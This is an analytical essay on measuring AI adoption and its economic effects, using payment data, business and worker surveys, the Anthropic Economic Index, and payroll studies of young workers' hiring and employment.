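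When Ramp published the January figures, Kharazian suggested that firms might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap would shrink. It hasn't so far. In October 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers. The method change accounts for some of the increase from 16%. The overlap is even larger among firms that use model-serving platforms, which offer many companies' models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of these firms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

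### Customers, spending and tokens

The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic "now sells more B2B AI than OpenAI". The index can't show this because, as the article itself explains, Ramp counted the firms that paid each supplier, not how much they paid.

Ramp does track spending on tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers charge for the use of their models, but only for a smaller sample of firms that use its token-management product. Anthropic received 51.3% of this spending in the week ending September 25 and OpenAI received 44.2%. Four weeks later the figures were 60.5% and 35.1%, although their shares of customers had barely changed.

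Prices account for much of the jump. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% in those four weeks and Anthropic's by 16%, while Anthropic's share of tokens rose by only 3.7 percentage points. A single week is also weak evidence of a trend. For October as a whole, Kharazian found that spending on OpenAI's tokens grew slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's.

Customer counts are an especially poor guide to revenue because a few firms do most of the spending. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms on Ramp. The index counts each firm that pays for AI as one adopter, but the top 1% of these firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, while the median firm spent $16.32.

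Spending by existing customers can also grow much faster than the number of customers. Sacra, a company research publisher, reports that about 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. It puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, paying about nine times as much. A forecaster who tracked only new customers would have missed this growth.

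For AI as a whole, the adoption rate is much higher than the share of spending. In September, 55.9% of the firms on Ramp paid for AI, but AI accounted for only 5.8% of business spending other than payroll.

### Who is in the sample

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that Ramp's index shows "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. The figure covers only firms that use Ramp, and Ramp (2025) acknowledges that its customers may be more likely than other firms to adopt AI.

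Part of this bias is measurable. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that 80% of firms backed by venture capital paid for AI in March 2026, compared with 64% of those backed by private equity and 45% of the rest. The overall figure was 50.4%, so leaving out every investor-backed firm would lower it by only about five points. The share also differed by industry, and in September it was 80% in the information sector and 33% in hotels and restaurants. These comparisons can't show whether firms that choose a newer payments platform are also quicker to buy AI than others in the same industry.

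Other errors push the index down. Ramp can't see employees using free tools or personal accounts, or AI built into other software. A firm that pays for a year in advance may also be counted only in the month it pays, unless Ramp corrects for this. It isn't clear whether these omissions outweigh the bias in the sample.

### Updates to software already in use

A supplier can also add AI to software that its customers already have. Google includes its Gemini models in Workspace, its package of office software, at no extra charge. Only 4.7% of firms on Ramp paid Google for AI in February, but many more had access to Gemini. An estimate based on new purchases would miss nearly all the firms that got Gemini through Workspace.

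Updates can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* examined mid-2025 use of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Almost all paid use of Anthropic's models there moved to the newest one within two months, because developers could use it directly in their existing systems. Half of eligible iPhones switched to the iOS 18 operating system in about five weeks.

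The second half of the updates took much longer. If the remaining iPhone owners had updated at the earlier rate, about 95% of eligible phones would have had iOS 18 after five months, but only about 70% did. These figures also exclude phones too old for the update, whose owners get the new system only when they replace their phones.

A high price can stop an update from spreading. A month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that firms bought, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The model cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens they bought. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some firms had set cheaper models as the company-wide default. The two-month pattern from 2025 probably holds when a new model replaces an old one at a similar price. An expensive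 new model is closer to a separate product that customers have to decide to buy.

If a supplier's free update adds an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) to every customer's software, the share of customers with an agent goes from zero to 100% overnight, but most may never switch it on.

Spending data offer a rough check on how much work AI agents do unsupervised. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that such agents would run at weekends too. If firms used AI evenly through the week, Sunday would account for 14% of tokens. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

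The falling share doesn't mean that agents are working less at weekends, because Sunday use very probably rose in absolute terms. It rose if total use grew by more than 1.6 times over those three quarters, and token volume rose by 37% in the four weeks to October 23 alone. Agents that answer customers or process orders would also be busiest on weekdays, when much of that work arrives.

### Systems that change slowly

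A supplier can update every customer at once only if it runs the software itself, as it does with most cloud services. A company that runs a program on its own servers gets new features when it installs them, and its oldest programs may no longer get any from a supplier. Many banks, insurers and government agencies depend on core systems that are decades old, some of them written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Other programs need the accounts and records in these systems, so replacing one is expensive and a failure can stop the whole organization.

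Contracts also slow the change. Ramp's *Business spend signals* notes that traditional business software often creates long-term commitments, which AI has not done so far. If customers sign three-year contracts, only about a third can leave in a given year, even if all want to.

The move to the cloud shows how slowly such a stock can turn over. Suppose a company with nothing in the cloud starts putting every new application there, and its new applications each year equal a tenth of the total. The cloud's share of new applications is 100% from the first day, but its share of all applications is 39% after five years and 63% after ten. Moving old applications to the cloud without replacing them would speed this up, as an update does.

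A company's mix of old and new systems limits how far an AI update can reach. Suppose suppliers run half of a company's applications and add agents to all of those this year, raising the share of applications with an agent from zero to 50%. If each year the company then replaces 5% of the applications that still lack agents with ones that include them, the share is only 61% five years later. A linear extrapolation from the first year would have given 100% by the second.

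A company with old software can still use some AI by connecting an agent to it through the screens that employees use, or through a small program that passes data back and forth. Coding agents may also make old software much cheaper to rewrite, as the Chrome team's project suggests. Both would make the age of a company's core systems less useful for predicting how soon it can use AI.

### Testing a forecast of AI agents in business applications

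In August 2025 the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The press release doesn't define the 40%. It could mean applications on sale, applications that companies have installed, or applications in which people use the agent.

The first reading fits the text best. Gartner addressed the press release to executives at software makers and told them they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents. The forecast is plausible on this reading because a software maker can add an agent to an existing product in one update. It is also hard to prove wrong, since Gartner later words it as "up to 40%" in the same press release.

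If the 40% refers to installed applications, companies could not have reached it through replacement alone. If they replaced an eighth of their applications each year and every replacement had an agent, the share would rise from 5% in August 2025 to about 20% at the end of 2026. Reaching 40% would require a turnover rate of about 34% a year or updates to existing software. With updates, the 40% could also refer to installed applications, though only where suppliers can deliver the updates.

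The 40% figure looks much too high as a forecast of use. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026) cites a survey in which only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents. If all organizations had the same number of applications, agents could be in use in at most 17% of applications. If the organizations with agents used them in a quarter of their applications, the share would be about 4%. Deployment has probably grown since the survey, but reaching 40% would require two in five organizations to use agents in all their applications, or more organizations to use them in some.

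Gartner (2025) found a much higher figure in a survey from May and June 2025. Of 360 managers of business applications, 75% were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already deployed one. All 360 worked at organizations with at least 250 employees, and managers running a single pilot are included in the 75% alike with those who had put agents into every application.

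## Workflows and tasks: firms that use AI and the work done with it

Published figures for the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about 20% to almost 90%. All of these are stock measures. The share of work that involves AI is much smaller and matters more for forecasts of AI's economic effects.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

The lowest figure, 19.8%, comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports 32% from a UK government survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The highest figure, 89%, comes from McKinsey's annual survey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

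| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Two weeks to May 3, 2026 | 19.8% |
| UK government | UK businesses | Currently uses at least one AI technology | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | A senior executive reports that the firm uses AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
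| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents worldwide | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | 89% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, found that the 18% of US firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Most of McKinsey's respondents don't work at small businesses, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

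Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though. The UK's statistics office, ONS, reports that 78% of the US firms in the executive survey used AI, while the Census Bureau found 37% even among firms with at least 250 employees. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions and from who answers them. A question that covers two weeks can miss a firm that uses AI once a month, and an executive asked about the whole company may count a tool that one department is trying out. Payment records such as Ramp's give a different figure because they count only firms that pay for AI.

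The Census Bureau's estimate of how many firms use AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 its survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. According to EIG, a US think tank, the share using AI was 10% in September under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the year before the change, so two more months of growth at that pace would have added less than one point. About nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from the new question.

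Joining the two series would badly mislead a forecaster. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI. It was about 12% in September 2025 under the old question and about 30% by February 2026 under the new one. Anyone who missed the change of question would conclude that use had more than doubled in five months. Under the new question alone, the share still rose quickly, from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

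The survey changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The new wording seems to have had little effect on the results. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of all US businesses using AI at 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then at 24.2% and 25.0%. The often-quoted figure of about 20% was therefore out of date by the autumn.

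### How many firms start using AI in a year

Two stock figures a year apart give a rough estimate of the flow of firms that start using AI. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found in early 2025 that 16% of businesses used AI. A year later the share was 32%. If no firm stopped using AI in between, 16 of every 84 non-users started, or 19%. If a tenth of the early users stopped, 21% of non-users started.

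Firms' plans would have been a poor guide to the 16-point rise in AI use. In the 2025 survey, only 5% of businesses planned to adopt AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. Even if every firm with a plan went ahead, about 11 of the 16 points came from firms that had no plans a year earlier. The share of businesses that said AI wasn't relevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

American firms' expectations were more accurate, over a shorter period. Their answers to the Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to January 2026 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the measured share in July was just under 22%. The flow of firms into AI use was also slower than in the UK. About 9% of US non-users started using AI between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, again assuming that no users stopped. The comparison is loose because the surveys cover different kinds of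 firm. For example, DSIT's 2025 survey left out businesses with fewer than five employees, while the Census Bureau includes them.

When adoption is fast, many adopters are new. If no UK firm stopped using AI, half of those using it in early 2026 had started within about the previous year. An average across all users can then hide what happens to a firm after it adopts AI.

New adopters can hold down the average depth of AI use even as earlier adopters use it more. ONS found that among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. ONS takes this as a sign of shallow adoption. But if the newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters did in 2023, the early adopters must now use about 2.0, an increase of more than 40%.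 ONS doesn't publish the split, so this is only a possibility, but a flat average isn't enough to show that adoption has stalled.

### From firms to hours of work

Getting from the share of firms to the share of work takes three factors:

share of work hours involving AI = (share of workers at firms that use AI) × (share of those workers who use it) × (share of their hours in which they use it)

Surveys of firms allow a rough estimate of the share of work hours spent using AI. US firms that used AI at the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. DSIT found that on average 30% of staff used AI at UK firms that had adopted it. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Multiplying 32%, 30% and 4% gives about 0.4% of work hours.

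Asking workers directly gives a much larger figure. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American adults about their use of generative AI. They estimated that workers used it in 4.1% of all work hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports from the same survey that about 41% of workers used it for their jobs in November 2025. Dividing 5.7% by 41% gives the table's figure for the share of users' work hours in which they used generative AI.

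| | From surveys of firms | From surveys of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI at work | 10% | 41% |
| Share of those workers' hours that involve AI | 4% | 14% |
| Share of all work hours that involve AI | 0.4% | 5.7% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about sixteen because one has roughly four times as many users as the other and four times as many reported hours per user.

Firms probably miss many employees who use AI. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each firm and acknowledges that this method can't capture "shadow" use, when employees use AI tools without the firm's knowledge. ONS found that 55% of British employees used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while only 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it. Executives may also misjudge how many hours their staff use AI, since a programmer may have an AI agent running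 for most of the day.

Workers may overstate their hours of AI use, for instance by counting all the time they spent on a report when AI helped with one paragraph. But they know whether they use AI, and their employers often don't, so the true share of work done with AI is probably closer to the workers' 5.7% than to 0.4%. Even if 5.7% is right, using the 32% of workers at AI-using firms as the share of work done with AI would overstate it nearly sixfold.

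The estimate from workers is also growing quickly. It rose by 39% in nine months, and at that rate it would reach about 10% by December 2026. The number of users seems to be growing more slowly. ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, up from 41% in November. Any fast growth in hours would now have to come mainly from existing users using AI more.

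### Effects that executives report

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's labor productivity (sales per employee) over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. These percentages include the 31% of firms that didn't use AI. If none of the firms without AI reported an effect, about 84% of the firms that used it reported no effect on productivity.

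The UK government's survey found far fewer adopters than the executive survey, 32% of firms, but half of them reported higher productivity. That is 16% of all firms, compared with the 11% of all firms in the executive survey that reported any effect. Plausibly, the two surveys found similar shares of firms with a noticeable gain, and the executive survey also counted many light users who noticed nothing. The questions also differed, and a manager can feel that staff are more productive when sales per employee haven't moved.

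A small effect would also lead executives to answer "no effect". Suppose AI is involved in 5.7% of a firm's work hours and cuts the time that work takes by a quarter. Output per hour then rises by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that gain is too small for most executives to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales. It would still matter for a national economy, where productivity often grows by only 1% or 2% a year.

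The executives themselves expected a gain of this size. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, 2.25%. These forecasts are about a year old and come from people who averaged an hour and a half of AI use a week, so they may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

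### New workflows and old ones

A workflow is the sequence of steps an organization follows to get something done, such as approving a loan or paying a supplier. An employee can use AI to write an email within a workflow without changing any of the other steps, much as a factory could switch to electric power but keep its line shafts. If redesigning workflows brings the larger gains, as redesigning factories probably did with electricity, the share of workflows that firms have rebuilt around AI may be a better guide to AI's effects than the share of firms that use it.

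McKinsey divides survey respondents at organizations that use AI into "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their organization's operating profit to AI and call its impact significant, and everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 high performers reported that their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. Combining the groups gives about 28%, so roughly seven in ten organizations using AI hadn't fundamentally redesigned any workflow.

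Even the 28% is a share of organizations, so a company that rebuilt one process counts the same as one that rebuilt fifty. If each organization in the 28% had redesigned a fifth of its workflows, under 6% of workflows would be built around AI.

Tinkoff and colleagues present redesign as one of the practices that distinguish high performers, but the survey can't show that redesign caused their profits. Respondents made their own estimates of how much profit came from AI, and a manager who has just reorganized a department around AI has reason to report that it worked. McKinsey also has an interest in the finding, because it sells advice on this kind of change. With only 92 high performers, the three-quarters figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

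In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 8,071 of 10,990 respondents, or 73%, worked at companies pursuing initiatives to "Reshape or Invent", which go beyond giving staff AI tools. This counts employees of any company that has started such an initiative, including those whose own work is unchanged, so the share can easily be this high while most workflows at those companies run as before.

Other surveys also find that only a minority of adopters use AI deeply:

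- In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of US adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, out of the 15 that the Census Bureau asks about.
- ONS found that only 10% of UK adopters with at least ten employees used AI extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size.
- Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, surveyed nearly 700 small and medium UK firms. Over half used AI, but only around one in ten had a bespoke system tailored to its operations.

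According to Ingham, 14% of businesses in the UK government survey rated AI's importance to their operations as high or critical. If this is a share of all businesses, fewer than half of the 32% that use AI consider it that important. If only adopters answered, the figure is 4.5% of all businesses. Either figure is a stock share, and either is much closer than 32% to the share of firms that would struggle if their AI tools stopped working.

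A company's new workflows can look quite different from its full stock. If a company sets up or rebuilds a tenth of its workflows each year and builds half of these around AI, then at the end of the first year AI will be central to half of that year's projects but only about 5% of all its workflows. Case studies of AI at work are biased toward the higher figure because writers usually choose new projects.

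The turnover rate for workflows is unknown but may be rising, and nobody seems to collect data on it. A company that replaces its software can change the steps around it at the same time. McKinsey found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Agents could also take over a workflow without anyone redesigning it, much like an in-place upgrade.

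### The Anthropic Economic Index

Surveys rely on what people remember or are willing to report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead measures use from its own records. Its Economic Index sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by the work task they most resemble. The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do.

The index's conversation shares divide the use of Claude among tasks, so they add up to 100%. In the first report, from February 2025, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37% of conversations, but only 3.4% of American workers had jobs in that field. Its share of conversations was therefore about eleven times its share of workers.

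Coverage figures count the tasks for which people use Claude at all. The same report found that 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters. By January 2026, the share at or above a quarter had risen to 49%, based on combined data from several reports. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2026 that Claude covered about 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations.

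The 37% conversation share does not mean that AI does 37% of programmers' work, though it is easy to read it as coverage because 37% and 33% both describe computing work. A conversation share does not measure total use, so it would still be 37% if every user talked to Claude a tenth as often. It can also fall while use rises. If coding conversations doubled and all others tripled, coding's share would drop from 37% to 28%, and a forecaster who took this for coverage would wrongly conclude that AI was doing less of programmers' work.

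Claude's users are also not typical. Programmers favor it, so coding is probably a smaller share of all AI use than of Claude's. Coverage, by contrast, is probably higher for AI as a whole, because the Claude figure excludes tasks that people take to other companies' models.

Coverage also doesn't measure the share of work done with AI, because a task counts as covered once enough conversations match it, even if most people in the occupation still do it without AI. When data from several reports are combined, a task stays covered once it has appeared, so some of the rise from 36% to 49% may come from having more data.

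Turning coverage into a share of work takes the same kind of multiplication as for firms. If AI covers 33% of an occupation's tasks, all tasks take equally long, and 40% of the people in the occupation use AI whenever they do a covered task, then AI is involved in about 13% of the occupation's work.

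## Jobs: hiring and the number employed

When AI takes over part of an occupation's work, employers can dismiss staff, hire fewer people, or keep everyone and produce more. Hiring fewer people is often the easiest way to reduce staff, because some workers leave every year anyway. Hiring is a flow and employment is a stock, so a cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment.

### From hiring to employment

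Suppose 10% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers replace them all. Employers then cut hiring by 20% and keep it at that level. In the first year they replace 8 of every 10 people who leave, so employment falls by about 2%. As the workforce shrinks, fewer people leave each year. Employment levels off at 20% below its starting point, when departures match the lower level of hiring.

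If E₀ is employment before the cut, x is the share of workers who leave each year and c is the cut in hiring, then

dE/dt = (1 − c)·x·E₀ − x·E

and the fall in employment after t years, as a share of E₀, is

c(1 − e^(−xt))

The table applies the formula to a lasting 20% cut in hiring.

| Share leaving each year | Fall in employment after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
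| 25% | 4% | 11% | 14% |
| 40% | 7% | 14% | 17% |

If 10% of a stable workforce leaves each year and hiring falls by 20%, the number employed would fall by about 2% in the first year, so treating the fall in hiring as a fall in jobs would overstate the first-year loss tenfold. If hiring stayed at the lower level and the same share of workers kept leaving each year, employment would eventually fall by 20%.

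The lower rows better fit young workers. About a quarter of workers aged 22–25 leave that age group each year just by turning 26, and others quit or change occupation. A cut in hiring therefore shows up first among the young, even if employers cut hiring by the same percentage at every age.

Employment can also keep rising after a cut in hiring. If 10% of an occupation's workers leave each year and employment is growing by 3%, employers are hiring 13% of its workforce annually. A 20% cut lowers hiring to 10.4%, so employment still grows by 0.4% in the first year. Researchers therefore usually compare employment with what it would have been without the cut, and the estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison they choose.

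### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. The latest revision, from August 2026, covers 3.5–5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

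The 19% is a gap in the number employed, a stock, relative to a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. It also isn't directly comparable with the study's earlier headline figures of 13% and 16%, which came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The researchers also measured flows into and out of jobs. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the jobs most exposed to AI. The difference in employment came from hiring, where a gap between more and less exposed jobs opened after 2022.

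By the formula, if 25–40% of young workers leave the group each year, a lasting cut in hiring of roughly 25–32%, relative to less exposed occupations, would produce a 19% employment gap after three and a half years. The same cut would have produced a gap of about 16% by July 2025, close to the measured 15%. So the gap could have widened since then without employers cutting hiring much further.

The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The missing jobs are less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%. The small effect is also consistent with the executive survey, in which few firms reported any effect on employment.

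### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn résumés from about 281,000 US firms and counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but employing 16% of the workers.

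Junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9% relative to those firms within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters continued to grow faster than at other firms. The May 2026 revision also measures from the date each firm first advertised such a role, and finds an 8% fall in junior employment eight quarters later.

Each adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison predicts and had 1.1 fewer junior departures. Departures probably fell partly because adopters were hiring fewer people and so had fewer recent hires who could leave.

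Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall of 4.0 junior hires per adopting firm per quarter as a cut of about 80%, because the average before 2023 was 5.06. That average seems to cover all firms, and adopters are about 4.3 times as large as the average firm. If they also hired 4.3 times as many juniors, the cut was about 18%. The measured 9% fall in junior employment fits the smaller cut better. If 30% of juniors leave each year, an 18% cut in hiring would lower junior employment by about 7% in six quarters, and an 80% cut would lower it by about 29%.

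The decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon, because not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. If so, the fall in hiring partly reflects firms' expectations, and it could reverse if they overestimated what AI would do. This explanation can't be tested directly with the data.

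*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) combines records of when firms adopted AI coding assistants with purchasing cycles that were already fixed, to help separate the tools' effect from other reasons to hire less. Firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside, while departures did not rise and internal transfers did not fall. For experienced workers, the tools changed the skills firms asked for but had little effect on the number hired.

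### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest number in this debate is a stock measure, a gap in the number of people employed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path.

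White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder of the 1.5 million gap depends on the projected path. If the projection were based on white-collar jobs growing a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the gap would be about 0.6 million smaller.

The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." The 1.5 million estimate doesn't establish this, because extra layoffs would leave the same gap. The payroll and résumé studies make it plausible, since both found less hiring and no increase in departures. The gap also wouldn't require a dramatic drop in hiring. If 10% of white-collar workers leave this kind of work each year, hiring about 15% below what the path required, starting in April 2023, would produce it.

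The report also finds that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share barely changed across the broader economy. If the share were normally 20%, for example, a 5% shortfall would lower it to 19%. This change is much smaller than the one in the payroll data, though the two measure different things.

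### Studies that find little or no effect

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a national study from Denmark and another from the United States found no discernible link between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement. Young workers are a small share of total employment, so even a large cut in their hiring would barely change the total.

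The Danish research, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is harder to reconcile with an AI explanation. Their first version, in 2025, found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. That result covers people who already have jobs, so it is poor evidence about hiring. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that their newer work examines early-career employment, which did decline in Denmark, and finds that AI adoption was not the main cause. The American payroll study measures the same kind of stock, so the disagreement is about what caused the decline, though it may also reflect differences between the two countries.

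The same review cites research by Iscenko and Millet on job postings, which measure intended hiring. In highly exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel after their peak in spring 2022. The same percentage cut in hiring lowers employment faster in groups with higher turnover, so these parallel falls may be consistent with the finding that only young workers' employment fell. If hiring falls 20% for everyone, the table gives a 14% fall in employment after three years for a group with 40% turnover and a 5% fall for one with 10% turnover.

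*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a compatible result using Census Bureau data on hires and departures. It concludes that hiring contributed to young workers' weaker employment, but not through the proportional effect on hiring rates that one would expect if young workers simply depended more on new hiring.

But differences in turnover between age groups can't explain the whole payroll result, because its main comparison is between workers of the same age. Still, exposed jobs more often need a degree, so their workers start later and more of the 22–25-year-olds in them are new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18–21-year-olds.

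Two measures of the same stock also give different results. The table compares the ADP sample with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large government survey of households. It shows how much employment of the youngest workers changed between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP payroll sample | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
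| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The overall ACS estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ACS and ADP data agree closely on office industries and differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau revised its population weights. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% is safer to read as a figure for the firms in that sample than as a national one.

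### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms cut hiring as borrowing became more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes their estimate for the most exposed young workers only from −17.9% to −17.8%. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

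Hosseini and Lichtinger tested whether adopting firms had reacted more strongly to interest-rate surprises from 2015 to 2021. They hadn't, and after an unexpected rate increase, total employment grew slightly more at these firms than at others. The surprises were probably small compared with the rate rises of 2022–23, so this is only a partial test.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because employment lags hiring. If 25% of young workers leave the group each year, a hiring cut that began in 2022 would still be widening the gap in 2026. The widening shows that hiring hadn't recovered, which counts against a purely temporary shock. Monthly data on the hiring gap would be a better test.

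Over-hiring during the pandemic could also make later employment look weak. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. Roughly 13 of those points reverse the earlier gain, and the other 17 put relative employment below its 2018–19 level. The result also holds without technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was most obvious, so a 2022 tax change that raised the short-term cost of software development is also an unlikely explanation.

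Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result much more. The estimate shrinks from −18% to −9%, and in a second sample from −19% to −6%, which is no longer statistically significant. The researchers argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. But disrupted schooling during the pandemic could also have hurt young graduates. The data can't separate the two effects, so AI's share of the gap might be half or less.

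The strongest evidence that AI caused the declines is where they occurred. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps the worker. Young workers' employment fell only in the first group. Interest rates, education and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern.

### Job postings and announced layoffs

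Headlines about AI and jobs often present flows, or planned flows, as changes in total employment. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which US stock prices rise more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fall more than 30%, with AI as the suspected cause. Openings are vacant jobs, so their number can fall by a third while employment grows, as it did in the ADP sample.

The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that entry-level postings in New York fell about 37% between 2022 and 2024, "eliminating tens of thousands of roles". The fall in postings may mean that employers left jobs empty, filled them internally or had fewer departures to replace. If hiring for an occupation with 10% turnover fell by 37%, employment would fall by about 3.5% in the first year.

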